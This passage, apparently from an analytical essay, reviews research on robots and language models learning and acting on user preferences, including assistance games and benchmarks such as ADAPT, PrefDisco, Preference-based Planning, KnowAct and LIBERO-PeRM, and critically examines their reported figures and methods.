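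Under this arrangement, the robot has a reason to ask. In the earlier leftovers example, after one demonstration of the user leaving the food out, the robot's best choice without asking is still to chill it, at an expected loss of 0.79. A truthful answer would remove that loss, so the robot should ask if the loss from interrupting her is less than 0.79. After a second matching demonstration, its best choice without asking is to leave the food out, at an expected loss of about 0.28. If the loss from an interruption is 0.5, the robot should now act without asking.

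The timing of a question also matters. Suppose the robot is preparing an apple and doesn't know whether the user wants a bowl or a plate. Interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.3, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she will take one or the other out of the cupboard while the robot washes and slices the apple. If the robot asks before it starts, the penalty is always 0.3. If it washes and slices first, and asks only if she still hasn't chosen, the average penalty is 0.12. A method that settles the preference before planning begins can't delay the question in this way.

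An assistance game also rewards the robot for complementing what the user is doing. *AssistanceZero* objects to assistants that only predict or replace a person's actions. If the user is carrying the apple to the sink, an imitator would predict "go to the sink" and follow her there, when it could fetch the board.

Assistance games have been difficult to solve, and the theory is still young. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the two players interact repeatedly.

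The theorem about planners also applies when the robot asks the user what she wants. To interpret "the counter, please", the robot has to assume that her answers reflect her preferences, and an anti-rational user would answer falsely as reliably as she put the fruit in the wrong place. But honest answers are a much milder assumption than optimal behaviour. Answers can also distinguish between explanations that actions can't, as when a user says that she has never thought about where the fruit goes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open.

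### Asking about breakfast

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models ask enough questions. In this benchmark, a model prepares breakfast in a simulated house, described in text, for one of 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as pouring the cereal before the milk or using the espresso machine if there is one, and between five and six of them apply to a typical task. The model receives no demonstrations, only a request such as "Prepare eggs for breakfast". It can search cupboards, cook, or question another language model, which plays the user and has the user's preferences in its prompt. Small programs then check which preferences the breakfast satisfied.

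They also trained a model to ask. In their method, Reflection-DPO, a student model attempts the task, and at each step a teacher model that knows the user's preferences chooses what it would do instead. If the teacher puts almonds on the cereal and the student doesn't, the student writes a question that might have helped, such as whether the user wants any toppings. The researchers measure how much the question raises the student's probability of choosing the almonds:

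usefulness = P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history)

If the gain is large enough, the student learns to ask that question at that point. Otherwise it usually learns the teacher's action, unless it assigns that action far too low a probability. All the models were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The table gives results for users not seen in training.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
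|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's actions alone | 16.5% | 0.9 |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Untrained, reasons in writing before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

In the top row, a student trained to copy the teacher's actions did worse than an untrained model that never asked questions, even though the teacher's actions followed each user's preferences. Patel and colleagues explain that the student lacked the information behind the teacher's choices and hadn't learned to ask for it. Presumably it learned to add almonds when nothing in its input explained why, much as a policy fitted to many households averages over them. Training may also have made it worse at finishing breakfast, which would lower its satisfaction rate because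 an unfinished dish counts as violating every preference about it. The satisfaction rate doesn't separate these causes. The student also never saw the current user's demonstrations, so the result isn't evidence against imitation that uses them.

Asking questions clearly helped, but with diminishing returns. Reflection-DPO asked 9.5 questions and gained 14.3 points over never asking, or about 1.5 points per question. Going from 9.5 questions to 22.4 added another 7.9 points, only about 0.6 per extra question. Some of those questions were useless for learning preferences, such as whether the stove was on medium heat, which the model could have checked for itself. Few people would put up with answering 22 questions.

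### When asking made things worse

*PrefDisco* tested the same skill in conversation. Li and colleagues took problems from ten existing tests, covering subjects from competition mathematics to everyday social situations, and invented people who wanted the answers explained in different ways, for example with more analogies or less jargon. They ran 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, in three conditions. The model received only the problem (baseline), had up to five turns to find out what the person wanted (discovery), or received the full list of preferences (oracle). Other language models judged how well each explanation suited the person, and the researchers rescaled the result:

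score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

If the baseline explanation earns 3 points, the oracle 4, and the explanation after questioning 2.8, the score is −20. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29 per cent), meaning that the answer suited the person less well after the model had asked what she wanted. The worst score was −50.4, for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test. The best was 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, still well short of what the same model achieved when it knew the preferences.

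The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match people's preferences better (a correlation of 0.445). Li and colleagues suggest that models that ask too few questions change parts of the answer that were already fine. But when the researchers fixed the number at two, four or eight, asking more questions improved the match on social problems and worsened it in mathematics and science.

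Attending to preferences also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2 per cent of the problems in the baseline condition, 61.8 per cent when they received the preferences, and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask for them, so two thirds of the loss occurred without any questioning. Writing down the right preference can evidently distract a model from the task, which is a problem for two-stage methods too, although preferences about how a proof is explained are very different from preferences about where fruit is kept.

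Both benchmarks make asking look easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because their simulated users answer questions from a fixed list of preferences. A person who has never noticed her own habit has no such list, and if she constructs her answer on the spot, the wording of the question may determine what she says.

Demonstrations can make up for some of this by narrowing down what to ask. Patel and colleagues describe APRICOT, a 2024 system that generates hypotheses about the preference from demonstrations and then asks the user to clarify. They object that nobody can provide several demonstrations of every everyday task. But where demonstrations exist, they can save a lot of questions. In the earlier example of the apple, the pear and the loaf, asking the user whether she always washes fruit would give the robot about 0.77 bits of information. Asking whether she washes everything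 would give only 0.10, because the demonstrations have nearly ruled that out. If she isn't sure, the robot can tell her that it saw her wash the apple and the pear, although this may influence her answer.

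## Does the error lie in finding the preference or in acting on it?

A robot that cuts a dirty apple may have failed to learn that its user wants fruit washed first, or it may have learned this and still planned badly. Better demonstrations would help with the first problem but would do little to fix the second.

Researchers can tell whether the error lies in finding the preference or in acting on it by giving the planner the correct preference and seeing how much of the error goes away. This is difficult with real people because nobody knows for certain what the correct preference is. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a preference first and generating the behaviour from it.

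### A benchmark that starts from the answer

The Preference-based Planning benchmark lists 290 preferences, of which 75 are action-level (physical details such as slicing thickness), 135 are option-level and 80 are sequence-level. To make a demonstration, the software draws a preference from the list, picks one of 50 simulated homes, and chooses suitable objects there. A rule-based planner then builds a plan from 17 basic actions, such as moving to an object, picking it up, washing it and cutting it. The simulator records a video from the demonstrator's viewpoint and labels the action in every frame, so the same session can serve as video or symbolic input.

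The benchmark has 5,000 test groups. Each contains three demonstrations and a new situation in which the model must plan for the same user. The demonstrations reflect the same preference but differ in their rooms and objects. They also include distractions, such as a DVD the user puts on the table while tidying away fruit.

The simulated user never forgets to wash an apple and never leaves fruit on the counter just because the fridge is full. This consistency makes a model's errors much easier to locate, but testing on simulated users tells us less about how the model would do with people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss subtleties in what people want, and say they are collecting real demonstrations with head-worn devices.

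Edit distance compares the model's plan with a single correct list of actions, so a good plan can score badly. Suppose the user wants a grape and a banana in a bowl, and the correct plan moves the grape first. Each fruit takes four actions. A plan that moves the banana first also satisfies her preference, but its edit distance is 8.

### Three conditions

Xu and colleagues run the models end to end, in two stages, and in a *true-preference condition*. In this last condition, the planner receives the correct preference, so any remaining error is planning error.

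The table gives average edit distances. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the 2026 version of the paper and the others from the 2025 version. The correct plans average 15.80 actions for option-level preferences and 35.87 for sequence-level ones.

| Model | Option: end-to-end | Option: two-stage | Option: true preference | Sequence: end-to-end | Sequence: two-stage | Sequence: true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
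| GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| GPT-4 | 12.23 | 2.23 | 0.12 | 27.85 | 16.45 | 12.29 |
| GPT-4V | 15.63 | 8.37 | 1.26 | 33.75 | 27.52 | 11.36 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.94 | 12.46 | 3.28 | 34.76 | 30.02 | 18.92 |
| Llama 3 | 14.74 | 9.67 | 8.22 | 31.79 | 25.46 | 19.02 |
| EILEV | 12.88 | 12.89 | 11.18 | 33.10 | 33.03 | 26.57 |

(The 2025 paper prints the spread around GPT-4's 0.12 as ±3.12, exactly the same as around its 12.29. If that is a standard deviation, something like one plan in 700 must have been wrong by 80 actions, so it looks like a copying error. GPT-5.5's 0.14 makes the average itself believable.)

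The gap between the end-to-end and true-preference distances is the error that a perfect prediction stage could remove. For GPT-5.5, this gap is 5.93 edits at the option level, and predicting the preference first removes 3.66 of them, or 62 per cent. At the sequence level, it removes 9.44 of 12.15, or 78 per cent. Predicting the preference first also roughly halves Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance, from 8.72 to 4.28 at the option level and from 24.51 to 12.10 at the sequence level.

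Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure is "largely one of acquisition rather than planning". The figures support this for option-level preferences. When GPT-5.5 plans from its own prediction, 2.41 edits remain, compared with 0.14 when it is given the true preference. But for sequence-level preferences, planning accounts for most of the remaining edits. The two-stage method leaves 12.48 edits, and 9.77 remain even when the correct preference is in the prompt. The abstract of the 2026 version is more careful, claiming near-zero planning error only for "categorical tasks".

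It is unclear how much of the 9.77 comes from bad planning. Some of it could come from harmless differences, like moving the banana before the grape, and these are more likely in longer plans. GPT-4's figure in 2025 was 12.29, so the newer model reduced it by only 2.5 edits, while the end-to-end distance on option-level preferences halved. Part of the remaining distance may therefore come from arbitrary choices in the correct plan, which no model could guess. Scoring only whether the subtasks came in the preferred order would help to settle this.

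The answer also depends on the model, and for EILEV and Llama 3 a better prediction stage would not have helped much. EILEV, a video model designed to learn from examples in its prompt, gained nothing from the two-stage method. It predicted option-level preferences about as well as LLaVA-NeXT did (38 and 37 per cent correct), but when both models were given the true preference, LLaVA-NeXT's distance fell to 3.28 and EILEV's only to 11.18. EILEV uses a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which apparently can't turn a stated preference into a list of actions. Llama 3 had a milder form of this problem. It named 73 per cent of option-level preferences correctly, yet more than half of its end-to-end distance remained when it was given the true preference.

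### Reading the actions or watching them

The best evidence that finding the preference can be the bottleneck comes from comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4V, because Xu and colleagues used the same model version for both. GPT-4 received the demonstrations as text and GPT-4V received them as pictures. When given the true preference, the two planned about equally well. But GPT-4 correctly named 86 per cent of option-level preferences, and GPT-4V only 48 per cent.

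The next table gives the accuracy of the prediction stage in the 2025 version, in per cent, with and without demonstrations.

| Model | Input | Option: with | Option: without | Sequence: with | Sequence: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text | 86.3 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 | Text | 73.0 | 39.5 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4V | Video | 48.5 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| EILEV | Video | 38.3 | 4.8 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
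| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 36.9 | 15.5 | 24.9 | 8.1 |
| ViViT | Video | 9.4 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

With demonstrations, every model given text beat every model given video, except DAG-Opt, which the table leaves out. DAG-Opt looks for dependencies between events and has no language component. It was given the actions as text and scored only 10 and 13 per cent. ViViT, which also has no language component, did no better with demonstrations than without them. Text input alone therefore isn't enough, and the language models probably did well partly because they had already learned what fruit and sinks are.

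A text entry such as "wash apple" also identifies the object, the action and when it happened, which a model watching the video has to infer. GPT-4V had especially little information, because each image it received combined four small pictures so that the demonstrations and the test would fit in a single request. So the 38-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4V overstates how much harder it is to learn a preference by watching.

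Xu and colleagues tried one, two, three and five demonstrations and found that more generally helped, most clearly in the planning stage. But five demonstrations sometimes made the prediction stage worse, including for GPT-4. An ideal learner would never do worse on average with more evidence about the same preference, so the likely cause is the model's handling of a longer prompt. They also found that the choice of demonstrations mattered far more than small changes to the prompt's wording, which fits the finding in *SAIL* that similar examples work best.

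### Naming a preference without watching the user

Without demonstrations, as mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 names far fewer sequence-level preferences, but at the option level its accuracy falls only from 92 per cent to 82. (The abstract says that accuracy without demonstrations drops "by over a third", which is true of the average but describes neither level.)

An accuracy of 82 per cent is suspiciously high. Suppose that for a given instruction and scene, two equally common preferences are possible, such as a bowl and a plate. Without any information about the user, nobody can choose correctly more than half of the time. If a fraction s of the tests have only one possible preference and the rest have two, the best achievable accuracy is

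s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to reach 0.82, s must be at least 0.64. The scene or the list of preferences would therefore have to reveal the answer in nearly two thirds of the tests, for example because only one preference on the list fits the objects in the room. If some scenes allow three or more preferences, that share must be even higher.

Common sense could help where some preferences are much more frequent than others. But the simulator draws preferences from a list that includes keeping fruit on the bed, which common sense would not predict.

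The two versions of the paper also describe this test differently. According to the 2026 version, the model sees only the instruction and the scene. In the 2025 version, the researchers remove the demonstrations and ask the model to predict the preference from the "test sequences alone", and in their prompt they ask what preference the last recording shows. If that recording includes the user's actions, the model still has one demonstration to learn from. In that case GPT-4's 74 per cent would not be surprising, because a user who puts a grape and a banana on the bed has largely revealed her preference.

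However, the 2025 description makes the sequence-level results harder to explain. Suppose a recording shows the user preparing fruit, then cleaning the counter, then washing dishes. If a sequence-level preference is just an order for two jobs, this recording fits three preferences, and a guess among them would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 was right 9 per cent of the time. So neither description fits the results at both levels well, and it isn't clear that the two versions report the same test.

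Under either description, the option-level test is a weaker measure of learning from three demonstrations than it seems, because the demonstrations add only 10 points for GPT-5.5. The sequence-level test, where they add 59, is a much better measure.

### Wrong predictions explain only part of the error

In a two-stage method, a wrong preference prediction can ruin a plan the planner would otherwise have got right. Xu and colleagues mention this *error propagation* as a risk. Readers can use their figures to check how much of the two-stage error it could account for.

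At the option level, GPT-5.5 predicts 92.48 per cent of preferences correctly. Suppose that in those cases it plans as well as it does with the true preference, for an average distance of 0.14, and let x be the average distance when the prediction is wrong. Then

0.9248 × 0.14 + 0.0752 × x = 2.41

which gives x ≈ 30. But an average correct plan has only 15.80 actions, and an edit distance can't be greater than the length of the longer list. A robot with the wrong preference would therefore have to write about 30 actions, nearly twice as many as it needs, and get almost none of them right.

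Even if every wrong prediction added 15.80 edits, one for each action in a whole plan, the average distance would be only 1.32, so at least 1.09 of the 2.41 edits must have some other source. A wrong preference should add fewer edits than that, because most of the plan is still correct if, for example, the model thinks the user wants her slices on a plate when she wants them in a bowl.

The same calculation gives less extreme results for the models of 2025. Each wrong prediction would have to account for 15.5 edits for GPT-4, and between 13.6 and 17.8 for the other four models. That is still high, since a wrong prediction would be about as bad as an empty plan, but it is possible. GPT-4 has a slightly lower two-stage distance than GPT-5.5 (2.23 against 2.41), although it predicted fewer preferences correctly.

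The gap may arise because GPT-5.5's statements are correct but imprecise, like the earlier one about going to the sink before using the knife, which doesn't mention washing. About 1.2 extra edits per preference scored as correct would be enough to explain the gap. The prompts and the information available to the planner may also have differed between conditions. If imprecise statements are the cause, the error arises when one stage passes its result to the other, and a researcher who scored each stage separately would miss it.

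GPT-5.5 can name the preference more than nine times in ten when asked to. If it did this whenever it planned, and followed its own conclusion as faithfully as it follows the true preference, its end-to-end distance would be at most about 1.3, even if every wrong conclusion made the whole plan wrong. The actual distance is 6.07. The model seems able to find the preference and to act on it, but it often doesn't find it while planning, so "acquisition" isn't quite the right word for the error at the option level.

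### Remembering an allergy and planning a picnic

Chatbots have a similar problem. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives 16 systems past conversations with an invented user, then tests each preference twice. For a user with a pollen allergy, the *Know* test asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The *Act* test asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies. The two tests run in separate sessions so the question about allergies can't serve as a reminder. GPT-5 judges whether the system's picnic advice takes the allergy into account better than the advice its model gives without any memory of the user.

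The benchmark, KnowAct, covers 1,000 preferences across 50 users and counts facts like allergies as preferences. The researchers wrote each one into the conversations in three ways. In the *explicit* version, the user says she gets hay fever. In the *incidental* version, she asks for help with an email that happens to mention her sneezing. In the *inferential* version, she describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy, but never uses the word "allergy".

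To measure how often a system acts on what it remembers, Feng and colleagues calculate a *utilization rate*:

utilization rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history in its prompt, recalled 99 per cent of the explicit preferences but acted on only about two thirds of those it recalled. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16 per cent.

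The recall scores are unlikely to come from guessing. Without any history, all four models tested scored below 3 per cent on the Know questions. This makes the 82 per cent in Preference-based Planning look even stranger, although a free answer is harder to guess than a choice from a list.

Preferences mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 49 per cent of them, against 80 per cent of the preferences it had to infer. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because a preference mentioned in passing never becomes the subject of the conversation, whereas conversations that only imply a preference keep returning to it. Similarly, in household demonstrations, a user's habit of washing fruit may be easier to notice when she washes three pieces in a row than when she washes a single apple while cleaning the kitchen.

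Several of the systems add a memory to GPT-4o-mini. Mem0, the most successful of these, extracts short facts from the conversations, such as "has a pollen allergy", and looks them up when they seem useful. It raised GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate from 16 to 55 per cent. These facts are explicit preference representations, so the result gives some support to writing preferences down. But Mem0 also shortens the input, since the model no longer reads the whole history of about 30,000 tokens per user, and the comparison doesn't show whether the explicit facts or the shorter input helped.

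### Where the remembered preference gets lost

Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They repeated the Act test twice, once with the original conversation in the prompt, so that Mem0 did not have to look it up, and once with a plain statement of the preference, which is close to a true-preference condition. The table shows what it took to repair each failure.

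| How the user revealed the preference | Failures | Repaired by the conversation | Repaired only by a statement | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied it | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Stating the preference beside the request fixed about five in six of the cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to act on it. Judging from the published recall scores, Mem0 recalled about 1,809 preferences across the three versions and failed to act on 40 per cent of them. Stating the preference would reduce that to about 117 failures, or 6 per cent, assuming Mem0 still handled the other cases correctly. Some failures might have disappeared on a second attempt even without the statement, though the test settings limited random variation.

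Feng and colleagues call the largest group "comprehension" failures, in which the model couldn't extract the preference from the conversation. That label is odd, because the model had just passed the Know test on the same preference. Some of these may be real comprehension failures, since in the Know test the model worked from Mem0's short notes and not from the raw conversation. But in many cases the model probably didn't recognize that the conversation was relevant. A request to polish an email seems unrelated to a picnic, and nothing in the picnic request suggests searching the email for symptoms.

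Following a preference given in the prompt is a different task from recognising which preference applies. Suppose a robot has stored 200 statements about its user, including that she washes fruit before cutting it, keeps plates in the cupboard, and doesn't like the radio on before nine. When she asks for "something for the children's lunch", the robot has to recognise that the statement about fruit applies, although her request doesn't mention fruit. In the true-preference condition of Preference-based Planning, the prompt contains only the preference that applies. GPT-5.5's distance of 0.14 therefore shows how well it follows a preference already selected for it, and it would probably do worse with all 200 statements in its prompt.

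Preferences about health and emotional difficulties had the lowest utilization rates in KnowAct, even though systems recalled the emotional ones better than any other kind. Choosing a park for someone with an allergy takes more reasoning than choosing a restaurant for someone who loves Thai food. If the same is true in the kitchen, a robot might reliably use the right bowl but fail to account for a visitor who can't eat nuts.

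### When a robot ignores a stated preference

The models in Preference-based Planning act on a preference by writing a list of actions, such as "place mug on table". The benchmark doesn't evaluate how the mug gets there. A real robot has to move an arm, and many preferences are about the movement. A user may want a mug set down with its handle facing outward, or may want the robot to keep clear of the stove.

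*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and text and produce movements of a simulated arm. The prompt states the task and the preference in separate, labelled fields, so the models don't have to infer anything from demonstrations of the user. The benchmark has 37 preferences of three kinds. Motion preferences cover the path or speed of a movement, and skill preferences cover how the robot does something, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User profiles describe the person and affect which object the robot should choose. For example, if the user protects her table, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

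Each run receives a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot also completes the task. The table shows results for π0.5, the best of the six models tested without further training.

| Preference | Tasks completed | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The robot completed every skill task, but its average satisfaction mark was 25 per cent. It may have followed the preference in a quarter of its runs, or every completed run may have received a mark of ¼, in which case the robot may have ignored the preferences altogether. The second explanation would also account for the motion preference results, where satisfaction is again exactly a quarter of the completion rate. For user profiles, the satisfaction and completion rates are identical because choosing the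 wrong object counts as failing the task.

These results are almost the opposite of GPT-5.5's at the option level. The prompt states the preference, so the robot doesn't have to find it, but the robot still doesn't act on it. The arm can make the necessary movements, however. After Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *PrefDisco*) trained π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfied the stated preferences, its average satisfaction rose to 82 per cent in familiar layouts but was only 28 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Before this training, it had evidently not learned to connect stated preferences with differences in how it should move.

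The trained robot did much worse when it had to infer the preference from context. In one group of tests, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that many only implied what the user wanted. For example, a prompt mentions that the mug has just come out of the microwave instead of asking the robot to hold it by its handle. Satisfaction fell to 43 per cent, though it was 70 per cent when the training had also included ordinary tasks without preferences. Some of the fall may be due to the tasks themselves, which come from all parts of the benchmark, but the fall resembles the gap in KnowAct between preferences stated in the prompt and those the model has to recognise.

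### Several preferences at once

Preference-based Planning tests one preference at a time, but a real request usually involves several. A typical meal in Patel and colleagues' breakfast tasks, for example, involved five or six. If a robot follows each of five preferences 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

The robots in LIBERO-PeRM had trouble with even two preferences. After learning two preferences separately, π0.5 satisfied both together in 25 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent satisfaction on what it had trained on. Li and colleagues also trained it on one preference alone and on the pair, then asked for only the other preference. It completed 37.5 per cent of these tasks and never satisfied the preference. It had apparently learned the pair as a single way of moving and could not separate out the part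 it needed. This should be easier for a planner that works from sentences, because it can delete the sentence it doesn't need.

When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task and ignored the preference in 33 per cent of runs, followed the preference at the expense of the task in 29 per cent, and did neither in 38 per cent. When two preferences conflicted with each other, its satisfaction rate fell from 63 per cent to 48 per cent, even though satisfying either one counted. A person would usually choose one or ask which matters more. Li and colleagues don't test whether a robot can notice the conflict, which it would need to do before asking.

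## Does stating the preference help, or only being told to look for it?

The two-stage method requires a model to look for a preference in the demonstrations and write it down, while the end-to-end method requires neither. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept any mention of preferences out of their end-to-end prompt and asked for actions "based on the observed user behavior". Given that prompt, a model could easily take three sessions in someone's kitchen as examples of how to format a list of actions. If so, the two-stage method may work mainly because its prompt contains the word "preference".

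### Looking without writing

The 2026 version of the paper includes a control for this, the *silent* condition (named "Preference-aware End-to-End" in the paper). The researchers told the model to infer the user's preference internally and output only the plan. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on video and Llama 3 on text. The table gives average edit distances.

| Model and type of preference | Plain end-to-end | Silent | Stated first |
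|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, option-level | 8.72 | 4.56 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sequence-level | 24.51 | 15.73 | 12.10 |
| Llama 3, option-level | 14.74 | 9.24 | 9.67 |
| Llama 3, sequence-level | 31.79 | 28.13 | 25.46 |

For option-level preferences, 94 per cent of Gemini's improvement came with the instruction to look for a preference, and writing the preference down removed another 0.28 edits. Llama 3 did slightly worse with the written preference than without it. Writing mattered more for sequence-level preferences, where it removed a further 3.63 edits for Gemini (29 per cent of its total improvement) and 2.67 for Llama 3 (42 per cent).

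Gemini's two-stage distance of 12.10 for sequence-level preferences is doubtful, because the paper's main table gives it as 12.57. The table gives 12.10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same spread of ±2.85, so somebody probably copied from the wrong column. Using 12.57, writing the preference down reduces the distance by 3.16 edits, which is still far more than at the option level.

The spreads are also odd. The main table describes them as ranges over three runs, but GPT-5.5's 0.14 ± 1.21 can't be one. Distances can't be negative, so three that average 0.14 can't include any above 0.42. The spreads more likely measure how much individual plans differ. If so, about 350 test plans per condition would be enough to distinguish a difference of 0.28 edits from chance, and the benchmark has thousands. I am more concerned that only two models were tested this way than that the difference is due to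 chance.

Gemini may also have stated the preference in the silent condition, because reasoning models like Gemini 3.1 Pro normally write working notes before they answer and may well put an inferred preference into words there. Llama 3 writes only its answer, so any inference had to happen while it was producing the plan, which makes its drop from 14.74 to 9.24 the more interesting result. But Llama 3's plain and two-stage figures match those of the 2025 paper exactly, including the spreads, so they probably come from the older runs. The 2025 planning prompt contained no separate instruction such as "prepare an apple", whereas the 2026 one does. If the silent run used the newer prompt, some of Llama 3's improvement could come from that instruction.

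Xu and colleagues defend the plain prompt by saying that users rarely spell out every constraint. But the silent prompt doesn't spell out any constraints either. A robot's manufacturer could add "work out what this user prefers, and follow it" to every request without knowing anything about the user. The two-stage method should therefore have to beat the silent prompt, which it barely does at the option level.

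### Other differences between the prompts

The written preference could account for the extra 3 edits at the sequence level, but the two-stage prompts differ from the end-to-end prompt in other ways too.

The prediction prompt lists all the possible preferences and instructs the model to choose one, while the end-to-end prompt has no such list. (The description of the silent condition doesn't specify whether its prompt had one.) The list gives the model information that neither the demonstrations nor its training supplied, so the data-processing objection doesn't apply to the list. For example, if the list includes "washes fruit" but not "washes whatever comes out of the fridge", the model will get the answer right even when both rules fit the demonstrations.

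Choosing from a list also makes the prediction stage less like describing a person in words. The statement in the paper's example, that the user goes to the sink before using the knife, doesn't read like an entry on a list of household preferences, so the model may have written it under a different prompt. If GPT-5.5 did choose from the list, a correct choice would have exactly the same wording as the true preference. Imprecise wording then couldn't explain the extra errors in its two-stage plans, although the previous section suggested it might.

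The second difference is that the planning prompt, like the formula for the planning stage, leaves out the demonstrations. An end-to-end planner has to write its plan after reading three complete sessions, including irrelevant details such as the user putting a DVD on the table while tidying away fruit. The two-stage planner may do better because it doesn't see those details. In the 2025 version, the planner read both the demonstrations and the predicted label, so the two versions test slightly different methods.

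Reasoning also complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that appears only among their older baselines, but suppressed its written reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. They say that "this setting did not improve performance", which presumably means that reasoning hadn't helped. With its reasoning left on, the model might have stated the preference unprompted and then planned from it in a single response. Comparing this with a separate prediction stage would be useful, since most people who use a reasoning model would try the single response first.

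A few runs on the same models could separate these effects. Each row of the table below differs from the row above it in one way.

| Run | Told to look | Given the list | Writes the preference | Demonstrations visible while planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain end-to-end | no | no | no | yes |
| Silent | yes | no | no | yes |
| Silent, with the list | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stated, demonstrations kept | yes | yes | yes | yes |
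| Stated, demonstrations removed | yes | yes | yes | no |

Comparing the third row with the fourth would measure the effect of writing, and comparing the last two rows would measure the effect of a shorter prompt. The control in the 2026 paper compares the second row with the fifth, or the third with the fifth if the silent prompt contained the list.

Researchers could also check whether the planner uses the statement. In the fourth row, they could let the model write "she washes fruit before cutting it", replace this with "she never washes fruit", and let it continue. If the robot still washes the apple, it is planning from the demonstrations rather than the statement.

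### Whether stronger models still need the step

A prediction stage would help a model less if the model already looked for preferences without being told to. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's models. Between GPT-4 in the 2025 paper and GPT-5.5 in the 2026 version, the advantage of the two-stage method over end-to-end planning fell from 10.0 edits to 3.7 at the option level. Most of that change came from better end-to-end plans, though the two-stage distance also rose slightly.

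At the sequence level, the advantage fell only from 11.4 edits for GPT-4 to 9.4 for GPT-5.5. As a share of the end-to-end distance, it rose slightly, from 41 to 43 per cent. The other models complicate the trend further.

| Model | Input | Option-level advantage | Sequence-level advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2025 version) | Text | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 4.2 | 7.6 |
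| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Text | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4V (2025 version) | Video | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 4.4 | 11.9 |

Among the models that watched video, the sequence-level advantage nearly doubled between GPT-4V and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prediction stage helps little if a model usually predicts the wrong preference, and GPT-4V named only 37.5 per cent of sequence-level preferences correctly. As models improve, the stage at first becomes more useful because its predictions are more often right, but it should become less useful once models make the same inference unprompted. The 2026 models seem to be well into this second phase for option-level preferences, but they show little sign of it for sequence-level ones.

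This reading is tentative because the planning prompt changed between the two versions, and the older models didn't all receive the same kind of input as their successors. GPT-4V received a few stills from each video, while Gemini received one frame per second. The advantages are also measured against the plain prompt. Among the newer models, only Gemini was tested in the silent condition. Against that condition, the advantage is 0.3 edits at the option level and about 3 at the sequence level.

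### An experiment in which writing the rule made answers worse

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, obtained nearly the opposite result. "CoT" stands for *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. They tested 16 language models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. In each problem, the model sees several pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, and has to produce the output for a new input. One problem includes these pairs:

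- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22]
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Other problems use grids of coloured squares or made-up words that stand for operations such as "repeat the previous word three times".

The models answered each problem either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Direct answers were right about 30 per cent of the time and reasoned answers about 25 per cent, a difference of 5.1 points. Direct answers were more accurate on average on all nine datasets, by margins ranging from 2.5 points on ARC, a set of grid puzzles, to 9.9 on RAVEN, a set of puzzles about rows of symbols. Reasoned answers did even worse in two more elaborate formats. They trailed direct answers by 8.0 points when the models alternated between thoughts and actions, and by 9.6 when they simulated a discussion among three experts.

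Some larger models were exceptions. On the list problems, for example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.3 per cent with reasoning and 54.9 without. But on two datasets where Zheng and colleagues varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the average advantage of direct answers grew with the number of examples. If the same is true of preferences, writing them down would look less attractive for a robot that has watched its user for a month than for one that has watched three sessions.

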